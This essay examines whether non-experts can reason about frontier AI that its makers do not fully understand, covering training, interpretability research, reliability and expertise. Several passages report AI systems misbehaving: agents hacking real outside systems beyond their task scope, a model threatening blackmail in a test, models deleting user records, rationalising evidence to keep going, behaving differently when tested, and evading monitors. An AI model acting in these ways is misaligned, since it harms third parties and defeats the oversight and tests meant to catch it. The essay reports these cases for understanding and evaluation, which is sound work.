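# Can a non-expert reason well about AI that its own makers do not fully understand?

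## What do the makers of frontier AI not understand?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. In 2026 the best known are Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models. They hold conversations, write software and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their capabilities, risks and effects on working life are public questions, and most people who have to form a view on them have no technical training. On other technical subjects, these people can ask an expert. But the companies that make frontier models say openly that they do not fully understand them, and some commentators conclude that there are no experts on them.

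An expert has far more true beliefs about a field than most people, and the skill to answer new questions in it. A pharmacist who has never seen two particular drugs on one prescription can still work out whether they clash. A person can have a reputation for expertise without being an expert, and the reverse. A non-expert, or layperson, cannot settle a question in a field from their own knowledge of it. Everyone is a layperson in most fields. The pharmacist, for example, has no idea why their car is making a grinding noise. Deference means adopting another person's belief, or moving towards it, because that person holds it. The pharmacist defers when a mechanic blames the brake pads and the pharmacist believes it without looking.

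A system is opaque when no one can follow its inner steps well enough to explain its behaviour. For example, most people can recognise an old friend in a crowded station, but nobody, including neurologists, could write out the steps a particular brain took to do it. AI models are opaque in this sense because of how companies make them.

### From random numbers to a working model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that nobody wrote instructions for the particular things his company's models do. He contrasts them with ordinary software, such as a food-delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer added that feature.

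Engineers begin a language model by choosing an architecture, which sets how many layers the calculation has and how numbers pass from one layer to the next. Most choose a version of a design called the Transformer. The architecture does not set the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each small unit in the calculation affects the others. A modern model has trillions of weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. The weights start out random, so an untrained model produces gibberish.

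Training on data sets the values of a model's weights. Software cuts a huge body of text into short pieces called tokens and turns them into numbers. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes how these numbers pass through the layers until the last layer produces the next token. More precisely, the last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training program already has the token that actually comes next, so it can compute a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The program works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it a tiny step that way. If "Paris" then gets 0.21, the loss has dropped to 1.56. The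 program repeats this across an enormous amount of text, and the model becomes good at continuing almost any passage.

A model that can continue any passage is still a poor assistant, so companies train it further on feedback. People or other models rate its answers, and for tasks like coding a program checks whether the attempt worked. Similar small adjustments then make well-rated behaviour more likely. Much of this stage is called reinforcement learning, and it matters a great deal. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises a comparison of models that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published in December 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss on text, around 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index that combines many tests of ability.

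Developers never write a rule for answering questions about France or for declining to help with a burglary. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes such systems as grown more than built, and Amodei extends the comparison to a plant on a trellis. The gardener chooses the species, the water and the position of the trellis, but not where each branch grows.

### What the makers admit

"We do not understand how our own AI creations work," Amodei wrote in the same essay, adding that this was close to unprecedented in the history of technology. The second claim is open to doubt. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they knew how, and that the effort to find out produced thermodynamics. The parallel is only partly fair, because the builders of steam engines lacked the physics but had made and fitted every part themselves,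 while the makers of AI can see all the arithmetic but did not design the parts.

Other laboratories say much the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in Geneva in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", which is research that tries to find out what the internal parts of a trained model do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted the remark the following year. In September 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the same column collected newer statements. Altman had written that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI becoming so capable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for hidden flaws in its models, had written that this auditing "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques.

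The people making these admissions have interests at stake. In his essay, Amodei also recruits for Anthropic's interpretability team, argues for export controls on chips to China, and says the company hopes to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. Still, the admissions seem credible, because a firm gains little with its customers by telling them it cannot explain its product, and researchers at rival firms agree. Their scope is less clear, because the three men were talking about different things. Amodei meant the internal steps by which a model produces its output, Hubinger meant the testing of behaviour, and Altman, in 2026, meant what the technology will lead to. None of them suggested that the companies do not know how to build a model.

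### Four kinds of knowledge

Engineers understand well how to build and train a model. They choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and they can measure the loss to three decimal places. They are less sure what abilities the model will have. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), which means it was better at predicting text, but it scored lower on the ability index (137 against 149).

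The makers also know a lot about how a model behaves when someone tests it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists several evaluations, or structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, that the company runs on its recent models. These check whether an agent gets round an explicit refusal, hides from the user an obstacle that stopped it finishing a job, or destroys or leaks data. The company also monitors models in real use and uses AI agents to try to provoke bad behaviour. It says that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, so all of these measurements are proxies.

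Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one would expect them to behave better when they recognise a test. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in use. Test scores can therefore help compare models, but the exact rate of misbehaviour they give may be too high or too low.

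Developers discover some of their models' behaviour only after it has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents assigned to solve a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Axios quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and carried on. The record of what happened was so large that investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

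A developer can know exactly what a model did without knowing *the mechanism behind the behaviour*. During safety tests of Claude 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave the model access to fictional emails, and it threatened to blackmail an engineer over an affair. Anthropic could describe the set-up and the threat in full but, according to Axios, could not fully explain why the model made the threat. Knowledge of mechanisms is the poorest of the three kinds of knowledge about the models themselves, and its absence is what people usually mean when they call AI a black box. It is a separate question whether anyone needs this knowledge to judge a system reliably.

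Disagreement is widest over *what the technology will lead to*. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 mostly academic respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that current approaches would yield artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area. The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work* contrasted that figure with the leading laboratories' belief that it would arrive within the decade. Amodei thought in April 2025 that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. The survey predates the models of 2026, and opinion may well have changed since. Even a perfect understanding of every weight in a model would not settle the question, because the outcome also depends on what companies, governments and users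 do with the models.

### The claim that opacity was "resolved"

In a 2023 briefing to the US President, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, the prominent venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz discussed the black-box problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models work internally. It claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", but did not say which advancements. Yann LeCun (then head of AI research at Meta), the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed the statement.

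Yudkowsky and Soares recount this episode in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* They are partisans, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but the replies they quote come from people in the laboratories and from the signatories. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, expressed the common view in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had made the same claim to the US Senate, conceded when pressed that it was untrue. Carmack said he had not proofread what he signed, and that it was "clearly incorrect".

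The claim was wrong, and it is hard to find anyone who still defends it, but that does not mean that nobody understands anything. Yudkowsky and Soares measure understanding against Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its builders could have said what every number in it meant, because they would not have put one in without a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares write that interpretability has come less than a thousandth of the way to that standard, though they admit they did not calculate the figure. The standard is demanding. Amodei notes that people understand many things, such as snowflakes and economies, in principle but not in detail.

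Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case of partial understanding. Around the end of 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which units inside a small open model were most active while it gave this answer. Some of these units normally responded to dates, to the attacks of 11 September, or to Bible verses. Read as dates or verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model got the comparison right. They had found part of what caused one mistake, but they still could not have explained how the model holds a conversation.

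### How far interpretability has got

These units are called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Each adds up the numbers coming into it and passes on one number, which is large for some inputs ("the neuron fires") and close to zero for most. Researchers initially hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing, but then they found neurons that seemed to stand for several. The most famous, in an image model called InceptionV1, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

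Most of the field concluded that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons because this saves space. That would make it pointless to read neurons one by one, so researchers turned to mathematical methods for separating the concepts. These methods had real successes. Anthropic extracted more than 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that match a concept, from one mid-sized model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion. Its researchers also traced chains of features. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported another such finding in March 2025, that Claude, writing a couplet, had chosen the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line.

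Later results were disappointing. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams drew different maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" also responded to anything vaguely awe-inspiring and to text with no visible connection to the label. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explained that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems.

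In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, withdrew his earlier interpretation of it. According to his *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. It also fires for foxes and for the corner of a pool table, and round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The mixture had looked arbitrary because researchers had described it with nouns such as "cat" and "car". Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, also estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had been able to interpret 1.7% of neurons.

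Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that those two percentages are not comparable, because the models and the measures differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. The 1.7% came from an old model, GPT-2 XL, and when Cammarata re-examined it with modern tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. That is still a large change, and other work is consistent with it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) showed that a short written description of a neuron can be used to predict with 95% accuracy, against random text, whether it will fire in a given passage. They add that some neurons do have mixed meanings.

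*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the evangelist is John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

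Nanda said the essay was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata's standard for saying that a neuron has a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that readable neurons can ever guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless might do something quite different in combination with others. The second objection seems right, and it is the more serious one.

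Larger models are harder to understand because, even if each neuron is easy to read, explaining how the model handles a single word involves more of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons must stay on at each token for 23 open models to predict nearly as well as before. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons.

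Amodei's essay set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In December 2026 the company's interpretability team said it had shifted over the past year from trying to understand a network's mechanisms completely toward research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less about how they reached an answer. Another is that Claude and other models have misbehaved outside the laboratory, attacking real systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants interpretability to help it predict how training will affect a model's alignment,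 meaning how far the model behaves as its makers intend.

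## Can anyone judge a system reliably without knowing its mechanism?

Some of the most useful medical treatments worked for a long time before anyone could explain how. Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported in 1763 that willow extract had helped 50 patients with fever. Aspirin, a chemical relative of the active substance in willow, went on sale as tablets in 1900. Its mechanism remained unknown until 1971, when John Vane showed that it suppresses the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever. The medical review *Aspirin* tells this history. By then, households had been taking aspirin tablets for 70 years and knew what the tablets were good for and roughly how many to take.

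General anaesthesia is a stronger case because researchers long assumed a mechanism that was probably wrong. William Morton demonstrated ether in 1846. For about a century, researchers presumed that anaesthetics acted on the fats in cell membranes, as *From molecule to oblivion* recounts. They later turned to proteins, probably receptors on nerve cells. *Neural circuits underlying general anesthetics mediated consciousness changes* (Zhou, 2023) reports that the precise mechanisms are still not completely clear. Surgeons still operated on sleeping patients, and anaesthetists did not need the theory to watch the patient and adjust the dose.

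Farmers, too, improved their crops for thousands of years by keeping seed from the best plants, without knowing any genetics. In the comments on the post *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, one participant puts trained AI models in the same class as plant varieties and most drugs, and planes and bridges in another. An engineer can usually explain why a bridge sways, while a breeder often cannot explain why one apple keeps longer than its neighbour. Others objected, correctly, that things in the same class can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A drug harms only people who take it, and a new variety of wheat does not resist attempts to control it. The analogies show that people can know that something works without knowing how, but they don't show how far such knowledge extends.

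### Accuracy before explanation

Some medical ethicists base a general argument on cases like these. Many doctors and regulators want a diagnostic AI system to explain its conclusions, but doctors often cannot explain their own. A doctor who adjusts a dose for an elderly patient with two other illnesses goes beyond the published trials and relies on associations that no colleague can inspect. Medical theories also have a worse record than medical trials. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because the prevailing theory implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most are based on a theory of the disease. If an opaque system finds more tumours than a transparent one, a hospital that insists on the transparent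 one will miss more tumours.

A well-known counterexample is a neural network that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death. It ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. They did die less often in its data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have sent home people in serious danger. Defenders of tested accuracy reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be using those predictions to decide who could go home. They want regulators to approve each system for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions, after trials against current practice. They also want regulators to keep checking each system in use.

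Frontier AI fits this proposal badly. Researchers can test a network that reads retinal scans on that one job, but a frontier model answers questions about rashes, leases and code, and nobody has a full list of its uses. How much a system does on its own also matters. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against unexplained medical AI in general. By that standard, a good average score is not enough for an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

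### Belief without inspection

Philosophers met the same problem earlier, in computer simulations of epidemics, the climate and colliding particles. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is right. The process is *essentially* opaque to them if, given their nature, they could not know them all. A long division is opaque to a child who copies the answer from a friend, but it is not essentially opaque, because the child can learn to check it. A simulation that performs billions of steps a second is essentially opaque to every human being, so nobody can justify its result in the usual way, by going through the steps.

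A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense too. People still judge their colleagues, mostly by what those colleagues have done before. Axios describes AI laboratories testing their models in much the same way, by setting a task and watching what happens.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this practice for simulations under the name "computational reliabilism". They argue that a researcher may believe the results of an opaque process if it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. An unreliable machine can make one good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next one will be good too.

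The drinker doesn't need to know about pumps and boilers, but does need some reason to think the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four possible reasons to think a simulation is reliable. Researchers can check the program against its mathematics and its results against measurements. They can see whether differently built models agree, as one team did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. They can look at the method's history of successes and failures. They can also ask experts, although Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak support on its own.

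Frontier models have only part of this support. No set of equations defines the correct output of a language model, so the program cannot be checked against one, although people can check its answers whenever they have another way of finding out. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between two separately designed simulations, because companies train the models on much of the same text. People have used language models a great deal, but most of that use was of models that have since been replaced. Durán and Formanek add that whatever is used to show that a process is reliable must itself be reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. This is a practical problem in AI, because developers often use one model to grade the behaviour of another.

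### What a known mechanism adds

According to Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Humphreys recommended that where scientists cannot remove a simulation's opacity, they should stop insisting on transparency, treat the system as a black box and improve it by trial and error. Creel thinks this gives up too soon. Her example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where software has to discard all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions that the detectors register each second. Some physicists have considered giving this job to a neural network, and others have called the prospect "a nightmare". Nobody can go back to the discarded collisions, so if a network threw away evidence of a new particle, the mistake would not show up in its record.

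Creel divides transparency into knowing which algorithm a system follows, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. Someone can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The developers of a frontier model, for example, can log a run in great detail without knowing the algorithm the model learned. Other philosophers distinguish how a network learned from what it learned. A hospital could understand every step in the training of the pneumonia network without realising that the network had learned the effect of intensive care.

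People who know a system's mechanism can predict how it will behave in conditions nobody has tried. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will bear a load it has never carried. Aspirin disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. A pharmacist who knows this can foresee trouble when a patient adds aspirin to another drug that slows clotting, even without a trial of that combination.

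The history of aspirin also shows that observation can reveal a drug's possible benefits before anyone knows its mechanism. Lawrence Craven reported that aspirin might prevent strokes and blocked coronary arteries, at some risk of bleeding, before Vane worked out how it acts. According to *Advances in Our Understanding of “Resistance” to Antiplatelet Agents*, the number of large trials grew substantially after Vane's discovery. Those trials, not the mechanism alone, established that the treatment worked. Relying on a wrong or badly incomplete account of a mechanism can do harm, as it did in breast surgery.

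People can also know useful things about a system without knowing its mechanism. One participant in the forum discussion compares a language model to a rocket. Engineers cannot steer the exhaust after it leaves the engine, but they can build the rocket so that the exhaust goes where they want. Similarly, a developer who cannot read a model's weights can still predict that any language model that plays chess well was trained on plenty of chess. Such predictions are rough, but they can apply to untested cases because they concern causes.

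### How much a clean record proves

People who don't know how a system works have to predict its behavior from past trials. To do this reliably, they need many trials that closely resemble the situations in which they will use the system, and a clear way to tell whether each trial succeeded.

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

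(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty, which is what "95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n" means.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but testers can't tell from these trials. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, they would need three million trials without a failure. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

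The limit holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. If 1% of the tasks people give the model are impossible as stated, and the model does something harmful in 30% of those but never fails at anything else, it will fail in 0.3% of all uses. That is 3,000 failures a day, three times the supposed maximum. Testers who included no impossible tasks would miss all of these failures, even with correct arithmetic. If they had drawn their 3,000 trials at random from real use, about 30 would have been impossible tasks, and the chance of seeing no failures would have been about one in 8,000. Running three million trials without impossible tasks would have lowered the calculated limit to one failure a day, while the actual number stayed at 3,000.

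A modest record can be good evidence of how a system will perform on a narrow task. Someone who has carefully checked a model's summaries of 100 similar contracts and found no errors can be fairly confident that the model gets fewer than 3% of such summaries wrong. But those summaries are almost no evidence of what the model would do as an agent with access to a firm's computers.

### Tests that were open to the real internet

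In 2026 some safety-related tests turned out not to be what the testers believed they were. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published at the end of July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. An outside partner had built the tests as exercises against fictional targets, and the instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

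Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, and then entered a real company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security firms that deliberately examine new software. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded and deleted user records. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed that moment.

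Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed from what it wrote. Its researchers had shown the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

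Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. Anthropic has since built simulated exercises of this kind. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of cases, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions occur outside the laboratory. In the imaginary case of the impossible tasks, this would be like having an estimate of the 30% but not of the 1%.

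Comparing test with use is harder still because a model that recognises a test may behave worse in it than in real use, as OpenAI found with its own models. In Anthropic's exercises, whenever a model did something severely harmful, its written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some respect. The exercises really were fake, so the models might act more cautiously in a convincingly real setting. However, Mythos 5 had done real damage while describing the real internet as a simulation.

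New models cause a separate difficulty. In the same exercise, Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs and its successor Opus 4.8 in 39%, then Mythos 5 in 82% and Opus 5 in 31%. Someone with an accurate opinion of any one of them would have been wrong about the next, and could not have guessed whether its rate would be higher or lower. Companies now release models every few months, so users have little time to build a record before it goes out of date.

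Anthropic has a partial explanation for why Mythos 5 did poorly. It trained the model without some exercises that reward accepting that a task cannot be done, partly because there was weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. An experimental version trained with a broader set of them showed less of the biased reasoning. This is the rocket-builder's kind of knowledge, about what causes behaviour, and it gives some grounds for expecting later models to do better. Looking inside the models helped less. Anthropic's interpretability tools gave only weak evidence about whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote, and the company found no single root cause.

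The trials were also less independent than the 3/n calculation requires. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model mistook the same real company for its target in all four runs of one test. When one employee misreads an instruction, a colleague may well read it correctly, but copies of a model are liable to make the same mistake in the same circumstances. Three thousand runs of a dozen scenarios are therefore much weaker evidence than runs of 3,000 different scenarios would be.

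Even counting the failures was difficult. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records of test runs, missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January. A second search covered about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also tested one of its automatic monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it was given the model's written reasoning, which mentioned a simulation, and about 50% without that reasoning.

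The company holds nearly all of these records. Outsiders, including most specialists, learn how a frontier model behaves by using it, running their own tests, and reading what its maker chooses to publish. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for these four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

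## Are there experts on frontier AI, and on which questions?

Experts know plenty about building and running AI models but find it hard to follow what happens inside them, according to Helen Toner, a policy researcher who was then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In her TED talk *How to Govern AI*, Toner (2024) reported that non-experts often tell her they don't understand AI, while experts tell her, "I don't understand AI, and neither does anyone else." People who think there are no experts on AI can quote that line, but Toner was talking about the inside of the models, which she said is hard to follow mainly because it contains too many numbers. She thought researchers might understand it much better in five or ten years.

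In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, concluded that no field of experts studied when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Answering that question requires comparing AI models with brains, estimating what a very large model would cost to train, judging whether economies can grow explosively, and finding out how earlier hype about AI turned out. No job or credential covers all of that. AI researchers know part of it, but Karnofsky thought that relying on them alone would be like relying on solar energy companies to forecast climate change. He still estimated a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 and about a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2060.

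In May 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes widely about AI, told several hundred corporate leaders that "nobody knows anything" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Nobody knows anything’ and ‘this time is different’*, Fortune). Mollick had been talking to AI laboratories and chief executives, and he meant that none of them knew how an organisation should use AI. He said anyone who claimed to have a playbook was lying. He also found it odd that AI companies were setting up consulting arms to help customers adopt their products, since models good enough to replace office workers should be able to give that advice themselves.

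Toner's claim is about how models work, Karnofsky's is about when a future event will happen, and Mollick's is about management. Any of them could be true while the others were false. If researchers worked out what every neuron in a model does, Toner's experts could explain how the model works, but a hospital manager would still not know which jobs to reorganise around it.

### What an expert has to know

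Alvin Goldman proposed defining experts by their true beliefs and their skill with new questions. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) adds that doing better than other people is not enough. If nearly everyone is full of false beliefs about a subject, a person who avoids a few of them is still not an expert. An expert must hold a substantial body of true beliefs, although Goldman admits that this threshold is very vague.

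Other philosophers have used historical cases to show why a threshold is needed. Democritus may have known more about matter than anyone else alive, but Fileva's *What Do Experts Know?* (2022) doubts that this made him an expert on what matter is made of. According to Grundmann's *Experts*, Franz Gall, who read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, had no expertise at all, because skulls do not reveal character. Someone can therefore be the best-informed person in the world on a question and still not be an expert on it. Interpretability researchers may be in this position when someone asks why a frontier model did a particular thing.

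Philosophers disagree about whether an expert also has to understand *why* their answers are true. Fileva thinks expertise requires this deeper understanding. Grundmann disagrees, citing the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs. If Grundmann is right, a person could be an expert on what AI models do without knowing how they do it. His view seems more useful for a layperson who wants true answers. But other mathematicians could look for the proofs Ramanujan lacked, while nobody can yet check a specialist's hunch about AI in 2040.

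Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions from its secondary ones. Primary questions are the ones researchers mainly want answered, such as whether a future AI system will escape human control. Secondary questions are about the existing evidence and arguments, and what prominent researchers think of them. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. Goldman concedes that there may also be a weak sense of "expert" for someone who knows only the secondary matters thoroughly.

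Suppose two specialists have read everything on loss of control, and one is convinced that it will happen and the other that it won't. One of them is badly wrong, and so is not an expert in the strong sense on the primary question of whether it will happen, but nobody can yet say which. Both can tell a layperson what the experiments found, which arguments depend on which assumptions, and who has changed their mind. People can have this valuable knowledge about AI's future even though that future has not happened. Karnofsky had much of this knowledge when he wrote that there was no field.

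People who only pass on answers don't qualify even in the weak sense. Grundmann imagines Max, who can answer any question in advanced mathematics because a brilliant friend always tells him the answer. Max has no expertise in mathematics, because he can't do any of it himself. Likewise, a commentator with a well-placed friend at an AI laboratory may be worth listening to, but mostly because of what the friend knows.

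### When experience produces skill

Psychologists long disagreed about which jobs make people good at judging things. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) suggested that this was because some researchers had mainly studied fields like physics, and others fields like clinical psychology, where experts have to judge human behaviour. The review found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and livestock judges. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

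Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired the skill of people like fire commanders, set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that experience produces skilled intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs a person can observe have a stable connection with what happens next. The person must also be able to learn those signs through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback.

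Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how they knew. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Feedback can also mislead. One doctor in the early twentieth century had a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

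Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". An auditor, for example, may be good with unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Neither the professional nor the client can easily tell which tasks the professional is skilled at. The professional's confidence is a bad guide, because people feel just as sure of hunches that aren't based on skill.

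These conditions apply to intuition, so people can sometimes do without them by calculating. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, simple formulas predicted better than professionals in 63, about as well in 65, and worse in eight. Formulas help most where the signs are weak, because a formula uses weak signs consistently.

### Five tasks in AI

The table applies the two conditions to the main things that specialists on AI try to do.

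| Task | Is the environment regular? | Is feedback quick and clear? | Where expertise exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models | Mostly | Yes for loss, slower for behaviour | Widely |
| Measuring models | Partly, since each new model may differ | Yes for scores, slow for behaviour in real use | In designing and comparing tests |
| Explaining mechanism | Yes in principle | Only for small parts of a model | On particular parts and methods |
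| Forecasting progress | Somewhat, over short periods | Only for near-term, precisely worded questions | Some in the short run, little in the long run |
| Predicting social effects | Hardly | Slow and ambiguous | On effects already measured |

*Training* comes closest to meeting both conditions. Engineers can watch the loss fall during a run, and they can try an idea on a small model before spending far more on a large one. Even so, they are expert in some parts of training and not others. Feedback on the behaviour of Mythos 5 took far longer than feedback on its loss, and Anthropic connected the model's recklessness with a gap in its training only after the break-in.

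*Measuring* a model gives a tester a score within hours or days, but the tester may find out much later, or never, whether the score meant what it seemed to mean. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, for example, missed one that was months old. Models that behave differently when they recognise a test also give testers misleading feedback. People who do this work can be experts on how models compare under set conditions but have much less expertise on how often a model will misbehave in an office next month.

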